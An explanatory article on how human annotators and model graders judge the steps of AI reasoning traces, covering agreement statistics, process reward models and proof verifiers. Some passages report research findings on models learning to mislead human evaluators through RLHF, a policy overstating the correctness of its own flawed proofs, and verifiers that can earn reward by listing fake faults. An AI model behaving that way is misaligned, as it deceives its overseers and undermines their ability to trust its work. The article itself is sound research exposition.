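The rules of Hard2Verify help explain why the work is so slow. Annotators grade every step. When a proof uses a theorem, they must check that all the theorem's assumptions hold. When the model writes that a second case follows "by a similar argument", they must confirm that it does. A step that relies on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong, even if its own logic is sound. If a proof overlooks a case, there is no faulty line to mark, so the annotator marks the conclusion as incorrect.

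Many labelling projects ask annotators for much less. Potato Annotator's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the documentation for a labelling tool based partly on PRM800K, describes a default mode in which the annotator clicks the first wrong step and the software marks every earlier step correct.

But the first error in a proof may be trivial. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts read university-level proofs to the end and separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which need only a small fix. One proof tries to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is recoverable. Step 9 treats the circle as the minimum because it is the only candidate, without first proving that a minimum exists. This second error is fatal, and an annotator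 who stopped at the first would have missed it.

Choosing what to label is also harder with proofs, because there is often no final answer that can be checked automatically to find the wrong ones. Kong and colleagues had a model judge each proof several times and kept the plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. They collected about 2,000 expert annotations, each covering a whole proof, to train an automatic grader.

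Many of the selected proofs were flawed, so a grader trained on them alone might have rejected too many proofs. The researchers had models repair the faulty proofs using corrections the experts had suggested. Other models checked the repairs, and the researchers added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs to the training data as correct examples. Uesato and colleagues had struggled to get usable corrections from annotators, but here the experts only had to advise a model, which did the rewriting.

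Other projects ask experts for one mark per proof instead of a label for each step. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), two experts marked 48 solutions from 0 to 7 and justified each mark in writing. They could see the problem, the official marking scheme, a reference solution and the model's solution. They worked independently, then discussed their disagreements and settled on one grade for each solution. Such a mark reflects the quality of the reasoning but doesn't show where the errors are.

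The experts in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) used the same scale and had similar material, plus an optional judgement from an AI system. More than 40% of the solutions went to two experts, who graded them independently. The AI judgement may save time, but it could also influence the grade. PRM800K's designers had withheld even a reference solution from graders to avoid bias.

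## How far can annotators' judgement be trusted?

Even well-screened annotators often disagree about whether a step is wrong. They seem to disagree more when the solution reaches the right answer, which is when step labels are most needed. Extra annotators and clearer instructions help with some causes of disagreement, but they help less when annotators can't follow the mathematics or find a wrong argument convincing.

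### Measuring agreement

The share of steps on which two annotators agree can be misleading when most steps are correct. Suppose each annotator marks 90% of steps correct. If they labelled at random in those proportions, both would mark a step correct 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would mark it wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. They would agree on 82% of steps by chance, so an actual agreement of 88% is only 6 percentage points better than random labelling.

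Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
= (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33.

Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. In 100 steps, these two annotators would each mark 10 as wrong, but they would both mark only 4 of the same steps. Krippendorff's alpha similarly corrects for chance agreement and works for any number of annotators.

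### Where annotators agree

People without special expertise can agree almost perfectly if the mistakes are obvious enough. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had at least three annotators look for the first mistake in each of 300 traces per task. The tasks were sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction and multistep arithmetic. Agreement (alpha) was between 0.979 and 0.998. The researchers chose these tasks partly because mistakes in them were likely to be unambiguous. In one trace, for example, the model drops "hypochlorite" from a list it is sorting.

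Annotators agree much less on open-ended questions. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) presents REVEAL, a dataset built from models' answers to questions such as how much water a school uses in a week. Five annotators judged whether each logical step followed from the earlier ones, and five judged whether a Wikipedia passage supported each factual claim. Alpha was 0.46 for logic and 0.49 for factual support. Eighteen percent of the answers had at least one step on which no three annotators chose the same label.

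Two annotators can agree on most steps and still have an alpha of 0.46. In the part of REVEAL without such disputes, 87.5% of the logical steps were correct. At that rate, an alpha of 0.46 corresponds to agreement on roughly 88% of steps, much as in the invented example.

Jacovi and colleagues also looked into why annotators disagreed. Of the 52 disputed logical steps, 42% involved a calculation or a unit, 31% an unclear reference or standard of comparison, and 29% a faulty inference in an earlier step (a step could have several causes). Of the 199 disputed factual steps, 26% required world knowledge or general inference, and 24% depended on how to define the labels.

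*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025) reported high agreement in law, where similar disputes might seem likely, with an average kappa of 0.82 between pairs of three annotators. But the questions came from a study guide to American civil procedure that included expert explanations, and the guidelines told annotators to check their labels against those explanations. The result also rests on only ten reasoning traces, all from one small model that the researchers had picked for its many errors. In a larger sample, about 30% of that model's steps before the conclusion were faulty. At that error rate, chance agreement on a simple right-or-wrong label is 58%, compared with 82% when 10% of steps are faulty, so the same raw agreement gives a higher kappa.

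The difficulty of the problems matters too. For *ProcessBench* (2024), the benchmark on which Fan and colleagues tested their grader, researchers added annotators, up to five per solution, until three agreed. The table shows how often the first three agreed and what share of the solutions with right answers contained a wrong step.

| Problem set | First three agreed (solution has a mistake) | First three agreed (no mistake) | Right answers with a wrong step |
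|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

On harder problems, solutions that reach the right answer more often contain wrong steps, and annotators find it harder to agree on where the mistake is. The agreement figures cover only solutions on which three people eventually agreed, so agreement across everything the annotators read may have been lower. But two annotators who disagree about where the mistake is may still both recognise that the solution is flawed.

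### How the choice of count changes trace error

Uesato and colleagues' project included both clear and unclear cases. On the solutions used to train their PRM, two annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. This agreement is slightly inflated because the researchers had used the same solutions to remove unreliable annotators.

To measure trace error, two annotators judged whether solutions with right answers contained any mistake. They agreed on 87% of solutions, but kappa was only 0.34. The two kappas aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ. Still, Uesato and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to the fact that mistakes can be subtle in solutions with right answers, whereas solutions with wrong answers often contain a fairly clear one.

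The published trace error rates average the two annotators' verdicts. A strict count would include only solutions where both annotators found a mistake, and a lenient count would include those where either did.

| Training and selection | Both found a mistake | Average | Either found a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, then Final-Answer RL; majority vote | 7.9% | 19.8% | 31.7% |
| Imitation; majority vote | 4.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
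| Few-shot, then Final-Answer RL; ORM | 2.1% | 12.4% | 22.8% |
| Few-shot, then ORM-RL; ORM | 2.6% | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| Imitation; ORM | 0.6% | 4.4% | 8.3% |
| Imitation; PRM | 0.5% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| Imitation, then ORM-RL; ORM | 0.0% | 3.4% | 6.8% |

For the first model, the strict and lenient counts differ by almost 24 percentage points, which is more than the gap of about 16 points between the highest and lowest averages in the table. But imitation has fewer trace errors than answer-only training on all three counts, so their ranking doesn't depend on which count is used.

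The benefit of training on an ORM is less certain. On average, ORM-RL had less than half the trace error of Final-Answer RL, but on the strict count it did worse by about one solution in 200. The apparent improvement therefore depends on mistakes that only one of the two annotators reported. The model with the lowest average trace error had no solutions, out of 200, in which both annotators found a mistake.

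The strict count isn't necessarily more accurate, since one annotator may catch a real mistake that the other misses. But some of the reported mistakes are doubtful. Uesato and colleagues published five randomly chosen trace errors from the model trained only on answers, and would have marked one of them correct. The annotator had rejected it because of a blank line before the final answer.

### Small error rates in long traces

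An annotator who labels each step correctly 98% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will label every step of a 30-step trace correctly about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰).

False alarms are a particular problem for long traces without mistakes. Suppose that 10 out of 100 traces, each 30 steps long, contain a wrong step, and that the annotator wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps at random. About 41 of the 90 correct traces would then have at least one step marked wrong. Even if the annotator also caught all 10 incorrect traces, only about one in five rejected traces would contain a wrong step.

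Length reduces agreement between annotators less when each step is easy to check. The word-sorting traces that Tyen and colleagues used averaged 11.7 steps, more than in the other three tasks their annotators labelled, and alpha was still 0.979. In REVEAL, the disputed answers were only slightly longer than the rest, at about 3.8 steps against 3.4. A long mathematical argument is harder to check because a late step may depend on a definition or assumption from much earlier.

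Careful reading also takes time. In *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), two doctoral students each labelled 100 traces divided into 775 segments. One took about 9 hours and the other about 12, or 42 to 56 seconds per segment. They only had to identify what each segment did, such as recalling a fact or checking earlier work, and didn't have to judge whether it was correct.

### When the model knows more than the annotator

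Grading steps requires people who understand them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of laying out a computer chip. Outcome reward can use measurements of the finished layout, such as its area and power consumption, but grading the design process would take detailed expert knowledge.

An answer key can make up for some of the expertise an annotator lacks. In one of the legal problems, Marla is in Denver for a two-year programme, and her plans after that are unclear. Many models concluded that she was still legally domiciled in Montana because the programme was temporary. But under the relevant rule, her open-ended plans count as an intention to stay indefinitely, so her domicile is Denver. A lay annotator might well accept the models' reasoning. Mishra and colleagues say that annotators need the expert answer to detect misinterpretations, which were by far the most common errors in the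 steps before the conclusion.

An answer key requires someone to have solved the problem already. Without a key, an annotator who can't follow a step can either accept it on trust, which rewards the policy for looking competent, or reject it, which trains the policy to keep to methods the annotator understands. PRM800K's instructions required annotators to reject steps that took too long to verify.

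Rejecting steps that annotators don't understand is the safer policy, and Uesato and colleagues list more understandable reasoning as a likely benefit of process supervision. But the model may then avoid valid methods that its annotators don't know. For process-based methods to stay competitive in general, they write, people will need to understand more, through training, work with experts, or better tools, including help from other models.

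### Approval without correctness

A model trained to win human approval can learn to make its mistakes harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the reward typically comes from a model of people's preferences. After this training, people approved more of the model's outputs, but the outputs were correct no more often than before. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming tasks.

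These evaluators had only 3 to 10 minutes per item, and they judged whole outputs. Reading line by line might give them more chances to notice a gap, and more time might make them harder to mislead.

Process reward removes one reason to manipulate people. A model rewarded for overall user satisfaction can gain by gradually shifting users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues point out that if people instead evaluate each action separately, such a shift doesn't increase the reward for the actions that caused it. However, their argument concerns effects on later ratings. The reward for a step still depends on how convincing the annotator finds it, so the model still has an incentive to make a weak step sound certain.

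### Clear traces and useful traces

Annotators may also prefer reasoning that reads well to reasoning that helps a model. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained models to imitate four kinds of reasoning trace, including DeepSeek-R1's original traces, summaries of those traces, and explanations written afterwards. They also asked 100 people how interpretable each kind was. Training on the original traces worked best, but people rated those traces the least interpretable.

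The study suggests a risk in labelling rules that reward clarity, such as PRM800K's requirement that a step be easy to verify. Those rules could discourage untidy text that helps the model reach its answer. The study doesn't show that the participants would have mislabelled steps, because they were rating clarity, not looking for mistakes.

People also have trouble seeing how the parts of a trace depend on each other. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg asked participants which step had influenced a later one, and checked their answers against counterfactual tests on the model. Participants answered correctly about 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

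Annotators need to know little about how a model produced a step to judge whether it is valid. Whether one equation follows from another is a question of algebra. But an annotator who labels a step as progress, or as the cause of a later mistake, is making a claim about how that step influenced what came after. If the model didn't use the step in the way its text suggests, that claim may be wrong even though the mathematics is right.

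### Guesses, dead ends and corrections

The labelling rules from the early experiments suit solutions that move steadily from one claim to the next. Newer models also guess, abandon attempts and correct themselves. Here is an invented example:

1. 17 × 23 = 381.
2. Checking that, 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 3 = 51, so it should be 391.
3. The answer is 391.

Under Uesato and colleagues' rules, all three lines count as incorrect, while a PRM800K annotator would mark the first line negative and stop. Neither approach gives credit for line 2, which many readers would call the best step in the trace.

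Self-correction can also go wrong. Wang and colleagues found that when models answered factual questions incorrectly, they had often produced the right answer early in the trace and then rejected it. An annotator grading such a trace would have to decide whether to mark a lucky guess as correct and whether to mark a reasonable doubt about it as an error.

Even the purpose of a segment can be hard to judge. The two doctoral students gave each segment one or two of 15 labels, including "backtracking" and "self-verification". Their choices matched exactly for 51.3% of segments, with a reported kappa of 0.508. When the researchers also counted cases where one student's labels included all of the other's as matches, agreement rose to 83.4% and kappa to 0.832.

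The higher kappa is probably an overestimate, because it implies that annotators would agree by chance only about 1% of the time. About a quarter of the labels in the full training data were "retrieval". Two people who each used that label for a quarter of segments would both choose it for the same segment about 6% of the time by chance, and chance agreement on other labels would add to that.

Annotators can also differ about whether a true statement belongs in a solution. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) describes a study in which eight people judged steps for relevance, arithmetic, consistency with earlier steps and overall correctness. Agreement varied widely, and the researchers suspect this was due to different styles of reasoning.

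The paper's example problem asks what Mr. Benson paid for his concert tickets, and the solution begins by working out what Mr. Doe paid for his. The paper counts this line as irrelevant, although its arithmetic is right. Under Uesato and colleagues' rules the line would count as correct, and a PRM800K annotator could plausibly label it neutral or negative.

### More annotators and narrower questions

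Duplicate labels remove most random slips. If three people each label 98% of steps correctly and make independent mistakes, their majority label is right for about 99.9% of steps. The chance of labelling a 30-step trace perfectly then rises from 55% to about 96%. But if half of each person's mistakes are misreadings that all three share, the chance rises to only about 73%, even though the labelling takes three times the work.

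When annotators disagree about a step, a reviewer can decide on a single label. Uesato and colleagues did this themselves for the 162 solutions they used to check their reward models. Like screening, this can add the researchers' own mistakes to the labels.

Jacovi and colleagues instead published REVEAL's disputed answers separately, with all five labels and each annotator's written reasons, and tested automatic checkers only on the remaining answers. This avoids penalizing a checker for rejecting a label that the annotators couldn't agree on, but the test scores therefore provide little evidence of how checkers handle borderline cases. If researchers filtered a PRM's training data in the same way, the PRM would learn nothing directly about borderline steps, yet would still have to score them when used to train a language model.

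The researchers also gave their annotators narrower questions. In one task, annotators assumed that every stated fact was true and judged only the logic. If an answer gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, the conclusion that Texas has more people is logically correct, even though the figure for Texas is wrong. In another, annotators compared a factual claim with a passage from Wikipedia. Splitting the work let annotators concentrate on one kind of judgement, and the researchers assigned some annotators to only one task.

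Even so, alpha stayed below 0.5, although the researchers had used three pilot rounds to select and train annotators and revise the task. No comparison group did both jobs at once, so we can't tell how much splitting them helped. Jacovi and colleagues think that annotators with knowledge of the subject, and clearer guidance on when to use outside knowledge, could reduce the disagreement further.

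Some of the remaining disagreement may be harmless, because random mistakes partly cancel out over many labels. Wang and colleagues make this argument for their own method, which uses labels only to estimate how often one kind of reasoning follows another. Estimates based on different automated annotators' labels differed by about one percentage point on average. With 15 kinds of reasoning, though, the average probability is only about 7%, so a one-point difference is about a seventh of the average.

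Averaging labels also doesn't remove a bias that annotators share. If most of them trust confident wording too much, collecting more labels will only teach the PRM that bias more reliably.

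## What changes when a model does the grading?

Unlike people, a model can grade every solution a policy writes during training. It needs only computing time, and it can score new kinds of solution as soon as the policy starts writing them.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe the change as a move from human judgement of each output to a reusable evaluator. People still shape the criteria, but they no longer apply them to each new trace. A model grader that misreads a step may therefore repeat the mistake in thousands of similar solutions, while an annotator's misreading makes only one label wrong.

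### Scores, verdicts and written checks

The model grader that takes the least compute is a classifier trained to predict labels. Researchers build one by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs a number. The classifier reads a solution once and scores every step. It always gives the same text the same score, but it doesn't explain its scores.

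A prompted grader needs no extra training. It is an ordinary language model that receives the problem, the solution and instructions, then writes a verdict on each step. Software can turn the verdict into a score by reading the probability the model gave to a word such as "correct".

A reasoning grader also writes its verdicts, but it is trained to check each step in writing first. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution that finds the surface area of a 4 × 2 × 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. The second step is that the cut removes three unit faces and exposes three new ones. The grader works out in writing which faces of the cube were on the outside, confirms that the two changes cancel, and marks the step correct.

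Khalifa and colleagues compared all three designs. Prompted graders were erratic, and changing a few words of the instructions could move a grader's score by 3 or 4 points. Many outputs contained no usable verdict because the model tried to solve the problem itself, repeated itself, or ran out of space. Most accurate checks were under 3,000 tokens, while many of the inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000.

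To fix this, the researchers had QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, check solutions from PRM800K. They kept 1,000 of its written checks that were in the right format, were not too long, and agreed with the human label on every step. These covered about 8,000 step labels. The researchers then trained other reasoning models to imitate the checks and called the result ThinkPRM.

The 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat a classifier built from the same base model by up to 8 points on ProcessBench, even though the classifier had trained on all 712,000 labels in the training set. On 86 questions in physics, which neither grader had trained on, ThinkPRM chose a correct solution about seven more times than the classifier did, a lead of 8 percentage points.

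ThinkPRM learned from more than its 8,000 labels, because a larger model wrote the checks it was trained on. But the labels still mattered. When the researchers kept every check whose final verdict was right, ignoring the verdicts on earlier steps, they had almost twice as many examples but got a much worse grader.

Writing out the checks takes more computing time. ThinkPRM typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per solution. At 3,000 tokens each, grading the 512 solutions in a DeepSeek-R1-Zero round would take about 1.5 million tokens. But averaging four independent checks raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points when a small ThinkPRM guided a search for solutions to MATH problems.

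ThinkPRM's scores also cluster near 0 and 1, so they are a poor guide to how doubtful a step is. Once it marks a step wrong, it is more likely to mark later steps wrong too. This does no harm if the first mark is right, because under Uesato and colleagues' rules every step after an error counts as incorrect anyway, but a false alarm can lead it to reject later steps that are correct.

### Human, model and rollout labels compared

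Alibaba's Qwen team made the closest comparison of label sources. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained three classifiers from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. One learned from the human labels in PRM800K. The other two learned from the same 860,000 solutions, but with different labels. For one, a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged the steps. For the other, a step counted as correct if at least one of eight rollouts continuing from it reached the right answer.

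| Source of the labels | Training examples | Finding the first wrong step (ProcessBench) | Picking a right answer (best of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model grader | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions that contain a mistake and one on solutions that don't. A grader that accepts everything, or rejects everything, therefore scores zero.

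The three PRMs made different kinds of error. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the test, the PRM with model-grader labels was lenient, accepting 95% of the sound solutions but locating only 22% of the mistakes. The PRM with human labels accepted 86% and located 30%. The PRM with rollout labels was worse than the others on both counts, accepting 54% and locating 12%.

Rollout labels are probably wrong in both directions on hard problems. A correct step may be marked wrong because the problem is too hard for any continuation to succeed, and a wrong step may be marked correct because a continuation recovers. On the easy GSM8K problems, where the model seldom fails, the PRM with rollout labels scored 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for model-grader labels.

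Only the comparison between the model grader and the rollouts is controlled, because both were used to label the same solutions. The human labels in PRM800K cover fewer solutions, which came from a different model and were all for MATH problems. The PRM trained on them did well with less data and a narrower range of problems, but we can't tell how much of its lead came from the quality of the annotators' judgement. Human annotators also produced ProcessBench's reference labels, which could favour a PRM trained on human labels.

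The model grader was also weak by later standards. When the researchers prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to do the test directly, it scored 61.2, higher than any of the three PRMs, so the small classifier trained on its labels lacked much of the grader's ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, scored 87.9 with only a prompt. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how labels from a grader as good as o1-mini would compare with human labels.

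### Why the order reverses

Best-of-8 selection is evaluated only on the final answer, so it can penalize a PRM that grades steps well. Suppose the eight solutions to the face-mask problem include the one with "2 days in a day", which reaches the correct answer of 12, and another whose wrong answer comes from a mistake the PRM fails to detect. A PRM that scores the "2 days in a day" step low will select the wrong answer. A PRM trained on rollouts will probably score that step high, because continuations from it reach 12, and its selection will be counted as correct.

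ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer but include a wrong step. The PRM trained on human labels identified the wrong step in about a third of them. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, an older set of rollout labels, did so in fewer than 4%.

The team's 72-billion-parameter ORM showed the same pattern. It scored 38.9 at finding the first wrong step, but it picked a right answer 68.9% of the time, more often than any of the three PRMs. Some published PRMs behaved much like ORMs. In more than 40% of the solutions they scored, they gave the lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer.

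The reversal is small, since the three PRMs are only one point apart at picking answers, compared with 16 points at finding mistakes. A simple majority vote among the eight solutions was right 66.2% of the time, so none of the PRMs was worth using to pick answers.

The selection results also depend on how the step scores are combined. Zhang and colleagues multiplied them, as Lightman and colleagues had, which makes sense if each score is the chance that one step is correct. But a PRM trained on rollout labels estimates, at every step, the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so multiplying its scores counts the same doubt many times. Using only the last score worked better for those PRMs, which suggests that the table understates how well they can pick answers.

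### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the model grader with the rollouts, keeping only the solutions where both placed the first mistake on the same step. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. The selection results hardly changed, but a PRM trained on this smaller set found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the model grader's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

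Agreement helps if the two methods tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each method finds the right line in 70% of solutions, and their wrong guesses are independent and spread evenly over ten lines. They would agree on the right line for 49% of solutions and on the same wrong line for about 1%, so about 98% of the labels they agree on would be right.

The filter misses mistakes that both methods make. It also removes many of the solutions that are hard to judge, so the PRM is trained on fewer of them. And rollouts may become a poor check as models improve. In a preliminary test in *Athena* (2025), rollouts from a reasoning model marked more than 98% of steps as correct, because the model usually recovered from mistakes.

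The PRMs that the Qwen team released used this filter on a larger scale. They scored 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench, for the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions, and both beat majority voting at picking answers. Fan and colleagues list them alongside newer graders:

| Grader | How it learned to grade | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 7B | Human step labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| ThinkPRM, 14B | Written checks that match human labels | 59.1 |
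| GenPRM, 32B | Written checks filtered with rollouts | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Labels on which a model grader and rollouts agree | 78.3 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | Prompt only | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | Prompt only | 79.4 |
| Fan and colleagues' grader, 4B | Reinforcement learning on answer labels | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | Prompt only | 87.9 |

The base models differ, so the table ranks graders, not training methods. Some prompted models now do better than PRMs whose training data was very expensive to label. ThinkPRM's lead over the classifier trained on human labels is smaller here than Khalifa and colleagues reported, though they compared it with a different classifier. o1-mini is much older than the other two prompted models, so a newer or generally more capable model isn't automatically a better grader.

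### Learning to check from answers alone

Fan and colleagues trained a grader on answer labels alone, using a method they call TIPS, and it learned to check steps. Their further tests help explain when this works.

Training raised one model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its checks before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it had to output the labels directly.

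As Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained, its verdicts on whole solutions kept improving, but its step labels improved only briefly and then got worse. It seems to have learned to recognize that a solution was wrong without finding the error. A version first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning didn't have this problem. The researchers suggest stopping training when the accuracy of the verdicts levels off and the written checks start to get shorter, a rule that needs no step labels.

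Khalifa and colleagues saw a similar failure when they chose training examples by their final verdict alone. Both their filter and reinforcement learning reward a written check that reaches the right verdict for bad reasons. Reinforcement learning also makes checks that reach the wrong verdict less likely, whereas the filter only discarded them. This difference may partly explain why answer labels worked better for Fan and colleagues, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

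Better solving ability doesn't explain the gains. When Fan and colleagues trained the same base model to solve mathematics problems, its accuracy on a 2026 competition rose from 53.3% to 55.8%, but its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. Training the base model to judge solutions instead raised its ProcessBench score to 77.7 and left its competition accuracy unchanged.

A grader can also locate an error correctly but explain it wrongly. Two annotators with doctoral-level training checked 60 of this grader's outputs. It had located the first error correctly in 47 cases, but its explanation was accurate in only 38 of those. The other nine still count as correct in the ProcessBench score despite their faulty explanations.

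Better step grading again made little difference to picking answers. Training improved the best version of the grader by about 25 points on ProcessBench, but its accuracy at choosing among eight solutions rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

### Rewarding whole proofs

TIPS relies on checking whether each final answer is right, which doesn't help with proofs because the question often states the conclusion. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader for proofs and used it to reward a policy. The grader gives each proof a single score, but the score depends on the reasoning.

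The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had a DeepSeek model attempt them. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the attempts, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

They then trained a reasoning grader, which they call a verifier, on these scores. The verifier reads a proof, lists the problems it finds, and gives a score. If s is the expert's score and s′ the verifier's, the reward is

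R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier that gives 0 to a proof the expert scored 0.5 therefore earns 0.5.

This reward has a loophole. If the proof is flawed, the verifier can give the right score while listing faults that don't exist. So experts also scored a sample of the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. It checks whether the listed faults are real and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

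R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format is 1 if the output follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Because the terms multiply, a correct score with an analysis that the meta-verifier rates 0 now earns nothing.

On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so the real improvement may be smaller.

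The verifier could then supply the reward for a policy that writes proofs. But when the researchers asked the policy to judge its own work, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the policy write an analysis of its own proof and rewarded both parts:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_analysis).

R_proof is the verifier's score for the proof. R_analysis depends on how close the policy's own score comes to the verifier's and on the quality of the analysis. If the format is right and the analysis gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

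| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A model gets more reward for admitting a flaw in its proof than for hiding it, and the most for fixing it. These incentives hold only for flaws the verifier can detect, because a convincing proof with an undetected mistake gets the full reward.

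The trained model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's grades. But the results don't isolate the effect of the reward, because the system also searched extensively for each proof, starting with 64 candidates, checking each one 64 times, and refining the best for up to 16 rounds.

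### Where people still judge

As the policy improved, its mistakes became more subtle, so the verifier needed new labels. At first, people supplied these labels with the verifier's help. The verifier analyzed each proof several times, and annotators checked whether the problems it listed were real, which is easier than finding problems from scratch. OpenAI had tried a similar approach on code in 2024 with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques that help people find bugs.

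When a verifier gives annotators a list of possible flaws in a proof, they can reject the false alarms, but they must still read the whole proof to find any flaws it missed. Annotators who come to rely on the list may stop reading that carefully.

Shao and colleagues then automated the review as well. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and whenever it reports a problem, several runs of the meta-verifier vote on whether the problem is real. The proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided the votes uphold enough of the analyses with that score. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard the remaining cases or send them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgement in quality checks.

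The whole automated procedure depended on human judgement, although nobody had to read every proof. The researchers wrote the grading criteria, and experts scored the first proofs and the first analyses, checked a sample of the automated labels, and graded the final results.

The weak point is the rule that a proof with no detected problem counts as correct. Repeated checks catch a flaw that the verifier detects only occasionally, but a proof with a flaw it never detects enters the next round of training with a label of 1. The policy's training also started from the verifier's weights, so the two probably miss many of the same flaws.

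### Mistakes that models share

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured the correlation between models' failures on a shared set of problems. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's failures don't help predict another's, and 1 would mean that both fail on exactly the same problems. The correlation was 0.68 between repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 between different models from the same family, and 0.47 between models from different families. So a grader from another developer is somewhat more independent of the policy, but the two still tend to fail on the same problems.

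In the same study, self-grading did worse than picking the most common answer. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem and used its own scores to choose one. On MATH problems, its choice was right 93.2% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the most common answer among the 12. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figures were 26.3% and 33.3%.

Liu's alternative avoids grading altogether. Four models from different developers each solve the problem once, without seeing the 12 solutions or each other's work, and the method picks the answer that most of them reach. This works because right answers match, while wrong ones tend to differ from one another. The method chose the right answer 96.6% of the time on MATH and 35.9% on GPQA. Four trained graders, including ThinkPRM and both PRMs from the Qwen team, did so 92.8% to 95.6% of the time on MATH and 26.8% to 32.3% on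 GPQA.

ThinkPRM scored lowest of the four on GPQA, and it ranked a right solution above a wrong one only 57% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This casts doubt on how far reasoning graders transfer to new subjects, although Khalifa and colleagues got a good result on GPQA's physics questions. Their test covered fewer questions, and a different model wrote the solutions.

The comparison favours the panel in one respect, because its members are large, recent models that solve each problem from scratch and can contribute knowledge that a small grader lacks. The panel also has to generate four full solutions per problem, while a classifier needs only one pass over the text. Liu acknowledges that when one member is much stronger than the rest, the panel does no better than that member alone.

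Voting fails when every model makes the same mistake. Liu estimates how often this happens from the models' average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, and the chance s that a model that is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer. For M models,

P(all agree on a wrong answer) = sᴹ × ∏ [(1 − a)k + j] ÷ (k + j), for j = 0, …, M − 1, where k = 1/ρ − 1.

The product is the chance that all M models are wrong. If four models were each 70% accurate and their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, of problems. With a correlation of 0.47, all four would be wrong on about 11%. With s at 0.5 as well, they would all give the same wrong answer on about 0.7%.

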